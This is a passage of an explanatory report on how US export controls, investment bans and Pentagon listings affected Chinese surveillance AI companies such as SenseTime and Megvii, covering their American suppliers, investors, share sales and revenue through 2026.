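In September 2025, the Associated Press published a much broader investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). It drew on leaked emails, confidential government documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews, and found that American companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to China's police, government and surveillance companies over 25 years.

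The flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang. Until the sanctions, Nvidia and Intel had worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add artificial intelligence to cameras. The slowdown is the best available sign that the listings had an effect, but that effect is hard to separate from those of growing public criticism and of Chinese suppliers replacing some of the American products.

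Other sales continued. Dell and VMware, then its subsidiary, sold cloud software and storage to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, and to organisations that supplied those police with data, even in 2022. Procurement records show that Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to Chinese policing systems, and contracts to maintain older American equipment, often through third parties, are common. Dell and Intel told the AP they adhere to export controls, and Nvidia said it does not work with police in China.

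Whether any of these sales broke the 2019 rule depends on the buyer. Selling an American server to a listed bureau in Xinjiang would have required a licence, but the rule does not name the police in Tibet. Raj Bhala, a trade lawyer at the University of Kansas, described the issues in general as "the kind of gray area that we put in exams" and said more facts were needed.

Kang also reports that a Shanghai company, Landasoft, supplied the software behind the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flagged people in Xinjiang for detention. Landasoft had earlier sold IBM's police analysis software and copied it in its own product, according to leaked emails. If Landasoft did supply the platform's software, it was closer to the detentions than most of the companies on the 2019 list, yet the committee did not include it.

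The United States has since added controls based on how powerful a chip is, regardless of the buyer, but these also leave a gap. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) examined procurement documents in a case study of vocational schools in Xinjiang and found that the required chips were below the threshold for controlled AI chips. An Entity List entry would restrict even weak American chips, but only for an organisation the list covers.

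### The law in December 2026

By December 2020 the Commerce Department had added 48 Chinese companies and government bodies to the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, and it added 14 more in July 2021. Entries do not expire. All six companies in Mozur's reporting are very probably still listed in December 2026, since no removals are known and each would require a unanimous vote.

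In its 2020 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the SenseTime and Hikvision entries under the names of particular companies, Beijing Sensetime Technology Development and Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology, and kept the familiar names as aliases. A listed company's entry covers its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. An American supplier may therefore sell to such a subsidiary without an Entity List licence if the goods are not meant for the listed company.

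The bureau tried to close this gap in September 2025. Its new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). If Hikvision held 30 per cent of a joint venture and Dahua held 20 per cent, the venture would face the same licence requirements as they do. A listed company's parent would not be covered unless listed organisations owned at least half of it.

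The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, which brought back the older test of whether a subsidiary is "legally distinct". The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. On 9 November 2026 China announced a matching two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) ties to the latest round of trade talks.

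In June 2026 the Trump administration was delaying the listing of more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, that an interagency panel had already approved for the list. It did so to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). This doesn't prove that the 2019 denial of a link to the trade talks was false, but it makes the denial harder to trust, because the same president's government later timed these controls according to its relations with Beijing.

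## What happened to the companies and their Western investors

The Entity List does not cover investment, so American shareholders could keep their stakes in SenseTime and the other start-ups after October 2019. The US government did not act against investment in SenseTime until two years later.

### The investors and their replies

Mozur's April 2019 article named four investment firms. Fidelity International and Qualcomm Ventures, the investment arm of the American chip company, were among the investors that put $620 million into SenseTime. The American venture capital firm Sequoia had invested in Yitu, and Sinovation Ventures, the fund of the Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee, had backed Megvii.

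Only Sinovation gave a substantive answer. A spokeswoman said the fund had recently sold part of its Megvii stake and given up its board seat, but the article gives no reason for either. Lee and Fidelity declined to comment, and Sequoia and Qualcomm did not reply. Lee had argued that China had an advantage in AI because its leaders were less concerned about "legal intricacies" or "moral consensus".

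Mozur has said that Americans should consider what kinds of involvement are unacceptable. This is difficult partly because some investors are much more closely connected to the police contracts than others. A fund with a board seat, as Sinovation had, can question managers about their customers, but a pension fund that puts money into a private equity fund may hardly know which companies it partly owns.

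BuzzFeed News' *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China's Surveillance State* covers these more distant investors, who had indirect stakes in SenseTime and Megvii. Most did not respond to questions. Only the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association answered on the record, saying it would evaluate its investment. BuzzFeed's case against Megvii relied partly on the Face++ accusation that Human Rights Watch later corrected.

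SenseTime had the most prominent American shareholders. The private equity firm Silver Lake held 3 per cent in late 2021, and Fidelity and Qualcomm held smaller stakes, according to *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment* (Lau, 2021). AVCJ's *China AI player SenseTime files for Hong Kong IPO* also lists the American investment firm Tiger Global as a backer.

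Accounts differ on which Fidelity company was involved. Mozur names Fidelity International, which is separate from the American firm Fidelity Investments. Lau and Hawkins write only "Fidelity" and count it as American. Mozur's account is more specific and probably more reliable. If it is right, US rules for American investors may not have applied to this shareholder.

### The first responses to the Entity List

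SenseTime's co-founder Xu Bing was in New York to encourage cooperation on AI when he heard that the Commerce Department had blacklisted his company. SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed" and would seek relief. Its founders planned to move away from hardware, which needed American chips, and focus on software, according to the South China Morning Post's *China AI champions like SenseTime are scrambling to survive Trump's blacklist*. The software would still need chips to run on, but customers could buy the machines from another supplier.

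*China's leading AI start-ups hit by U.S. blacklisting*, a Financial Times report reprinted in the Los Angeles Times, includes the other companies' reactions. Megvii said the decision had no factual basis, Dahua expressed its "strong protest", and Yitu declined to comment. Several investors also declined to comment, including SenseTime backers Silver Lake, Fidelity and SoftBank, as well as Macquarie and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which had joined Megvii's latest funding round.

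Analysts expected the damage to be limited. The investment bank Jefferies pointed out that the companies could keep using the computers they already had. Bernstein, a research firm, estimated that Hikvision would lose only about 10 per cent of its revenue once its stock of key components ran out, and a smaller share of its profit. But shares in Ambarella, an American chip supplier to Hikvision, fell by as much as 12 per cent.

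Megvii suffered the clearest setback. It had already applied to sell shares in Hong Kong when the US blacklisted it. One of its bankers said afterwards that there was "no change to plans now", but the sale never took place. Local investors and activists petitioned the stock exchange to reject Megvii, Lau reports, and the company sent the exchange's listing committee a 600-page document to show that its ties to Xinjiang were "minimal". In March 2021 it applied in Shanghai instead.

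The accusations about Xinjiang very probably contributed to this failure, since Megvii devoted 600 pages to answering them. The Entity List's effect is harder to judge, because the petitioners could have made the same case without it.

### Supplies and partners in 2020

By May 2020 the effect on SenseTime looked "muted" to Hawkins. Xu Bing told her the company had prepared for sanctions and had "a sufficient level of hardware reserve", though it would not say how long the reserve would last. Mark Li, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein, said American suppliers were finding ways around part of the ban. Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, believed some blacklisted companies were buying American chips from unofficial resellers abroad. Li and Triolo were giving informed opinions rather than documenting sales. Journalists later reported that SenseTime had kept its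 access to restricted chips through intermediaries.

A stricter ban might have hurt much more. In September 2020 Millward and Peterson wrote that Western companies were still selling Chinese firms chips and storage equipment for which China had no viable domestic alternatives. The muted effect was therefore due more to stockpiles and gaps in the controls than to the companies' independence from American suppliers.

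In November 2020 Feng and Xue, in *China's AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business*, also found that supplies had suffered less than people had feared. They thought the start-ups' dependence on government orders for surveillance cameras was a bigger problem, because that market had become saturated. Surveillance had accounted for 53.8 per cent of AI applications in China in 2019.

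The American partners mostly stayed. Hawkins found that the data company PitchBook still listed Silver Lake, Qualcomm, Tiger Global and Fidelity as investors in SenseTime. Qualcomm also had a joint venture with the company. Only Fidelity commented, recognising "valid concerns" about surveillance in Xinjiang and saying SenseTime had assured it of "strict compliance procedures". That assurance is weak because it came from the company under suspicion.

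SenseTime gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) money for research, which supported 27 projects involving about 50 faculty members. After the blacklisting, MIT said it would review the relationship, but it did not return the donations.

SenseTime's revenue kept growing, by 63 per cent in 2019, 14 per cent in 2020 and 36 per cent in 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2021*. Hawkins cites a PitchBook estimate of about $750 million for 2019, which is much too high. The company's accounts give RMB 3.03 billion, or roughly $440 million.

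The timing of SenseTime's sales within 2020 suggests that the pandemic, rather than the export restrictions, caused that year's weak growth, although 2020 was also the first full year under the restrictions. Global Venturing's *SenseTime feels its way toward* gives revenue of RMB 1.65 billion for the first half of 2021, almost 92 per cent more than a year earlier. The first half of 2020 must therefore have brought in only about RMB 0.86 billion, a quarter of that year's total, whereas the first half of 2021 brought in 35 per cent of its year's total. Sales were unusually poor in the early months of the pandemic and then recovered while the restrictions stayed in place.

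### The Treasury list and SenseTime's share sale

The US Treasury put SenseTime on the list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies" on 10 December 2021, the day the company was due to price its shares for a sale in Hong Kong. The Treasury said SenseTime's technology had enabled serious human rights abuses in Xinjiang. SenseTime rejected the accusation and regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical disputes".

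Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of a company on this list. The list does not impose full blocking sanctions, which would freeze a company's American property and forbid most dealings with it, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*. The Treasury had already listed Hikvision in June 2021, and it added Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk six days after SenseTime.

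SenseTime postponed the sale on 13 December, promised to refund the investors who had paid for shares, and began again a week later. In the new documents, *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021), its American lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, argue that the Treasury's blacklisting barely affected the sale. The Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited, a subsidiary with no publicly traded shares, but not its parent, which was selling the shares in Hong Kong. The lawyers rely on the Treasury's published guidance that the restriction covers only the legal entity named, not its parent or subsidiaries.

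On this reading, an American fund that already owned shares in the parent could keep them, and could buy more or sell them once trading began. If the Treasury had named the parent, the fund would have had to stop buying on 8 February 2022. It could still have sold its shares until 10 December 2022, a year after the designation, but only to divest.

The lawyers were working for SenseTime, but their reading follows the guidance closely. Many press accounts, including Lau's, overstated the listing by describing it as a general ban on American investment in SenseTime. The company nevertheless excluded American investors from the new sale, citing the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US rules. It also warned buyers that the Treasury might name the parent later and that existing American shareholders might sell.

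Chinese state money replaced foreign money in SenseTime's Hong Kong IPO. The company dropped its overseas cornerstone investors (investors who agree before a share sale to buy a fixed amount), according to Yicai Global's *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors*. Nine cornerstone investors committed $512 million, Fortune reported. They included the state-backed Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund and several bodies from Shanghai.

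SenseTime sought up to $767 million and raised $740.5 million, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime's Shares Pop on Delayed Hong Kong Debut*. Cornerstone investors' commitments equalled 69 per cent of the sum raised. Trading was due to start on 30 December, 13 days later than first planned. In the short term, the Treasury's action changed who paid for the shares far more than how much the company raised. It may also have lowered the price, since the shares sold at the bottom of the offered range, but that range was itself an estimate of demand, as in any company's offering.

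### SenseTime's business after the share sale

| Period | SenseTime's revenue (RMB bn) | Valuation or share price |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.85 | $4.5 bn (May) |
| 2019 | 3.03 | $7.5 bn (October) |
| 2020 | 3.45 | $12 bn (late 2020) |
| 2021 | 4.70 | HK$3.85 a share in the Hong Kong sale |
| 2024 | About 3.77 | |
| 2025 | 5.02 | |
| First half of 2026 | 2.91 | $11 bn (April); HK$1.505 a share (August) |

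Private investors raised their valuation of SenseTime from $7.5 billion to $12 billion while it was on the Entity List. Its stock market value was lower in April 2026, at about $11 billion, according to Caproasia's *SenseTime IPO* (2026). In August the shares opened at HK$1.505 after a profit forecast, according to Bamboo Works' *SenseTime logs maiden profit in first half of 2026* (2026). That was 61 per cent below the IPO price.

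SenseTime's revenue also fell after 2021. AASTOCKS's *SENSETIME-W Annual Loss Narrows to RMB1.766B* reports revenue growth of 32.9 per cent in 2025, which implies about RMB 3.77 billion in 2024, a fifth less than in 2021. The decline followed the Treasury listing, which restricted trading in the company's shares but did not stop Chinese cities from buying its software.

Weak demand from local governments is a better explanation. The strain was already visible in Xinjiang in 2019. Buckley and Mozur reported that year that Yengisar county, near Kashgar, had warned of a "huge shortfall" after its security spending and admitted to RMB 1 billion of previously undeclared debt. Xinjiang was an extreme case because it spent so heavily on police and camps, but the saturated market Feng and Xue described was national, and SenseTime had told investors that public bodies were slow to pay. The pandemic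 further strained sales and public budgets. The available figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

SenseTime's recovery came from a different business, generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Generative AI brought in 79.9 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Computer vision, the field that includes facial recognition, brought in 17.1 per cent, or RMB 497 million.

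SenseTime now reports revenue by technology, so the closest guide to its old sales to cities and police is its computer vision revenue, which also includes commercial and overseas customers. Even with those customers included, the computer vision business would earn about RMB 1 billion a year at the rate of early 2026, less than the RMB 1.27 billion that SenseTime earned from cities alone in 2019. The company, which Mozur described as a surveillance supplier, now gets only a small part of its income from that work.

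SenseTime also made a profit of RMB 617 million in the first half of 2026, its first since the share sale. The profit came from RMB 2.1 billion in other gains, mostly from the rising value of its investments and the disposal of subsidiaries, rather than from its main business. By the company's own adjusted measure, which excludes items such as changes in the value of investments, it lost RMB 386 million.

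The Entity List may matter more to this new business than it did to the old one, because generative AI needs far more computing power than matching faces. SenseTime adapted its SenseNova U1 model to chips from more than ten Chinese manufacturers by the day of release, and it is building a computing centre with Chinese chips in Hong Kong. Some of this work would have made sense without the blacklisting, since the Chinese government promotes domestic chips and later US controls restrict advanced chips for every Chinese buyer. The rest is a result of the blacklisting, and no accounts list its cost separately.

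### The Pentagon list of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Department of Defense expanded its own list of "Chinese military companies" from 134 to 188 names (Shi 2026, *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect*). From 30 June 2026 the Pentagon cannot sign or renew contracts directly with these companies, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later (The Next Web, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). The list does not itself forbid Americans to own the companies' shares.

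Five of the six companies in Mozur's reporting are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The table gives the main links to the Chinese state that the Department of Defense alleges in its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). "State-owned" here means indirectly owned through the commission that manages the central government's companies. The notice does not give the size of any stake.

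| Company | Added to the Entity List | Links alleged by the Pentagon, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | October 2019 | State-owned; directly affiliated with the Chinese military |
| Dahua | October 2019 | State-owned; affiliated with the industry ministry |
| SenseTime | October 2019 | Affiliated with the state assets commission and the industry ministry |
| Megvii | October 2019 | Not on the Pentagon list |
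| Yitu | October 2019 | State-owned; indirectly affiliated with the Chinese military |
| CloudWalk | June 2020 | State-owned; received help through a state programme for selected small companies |

Dahua's largest holder of freely tradable shares in 2019 was a private individual, which makes the claim of state ownership surprising. But the Pentagon counts indirect ownership, and a minority stake held by a state company could be enough. The notice lists SenseTime Group, Inc., the parent company that sold shares in Hong Kong, rather than the subsidiary that the Treasury listed in 2021.

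None of the five entries mentions Xinjiang, Uyghurs or surveillance. The Commerce Department had listed the same companies for their part in repression, but the Pentagon cites their ties to China's military and industrial policy. Megvii is also not among the ten companies that the notice removes, so its absence from the list does not reflect a decision in June 2026 to clear it.
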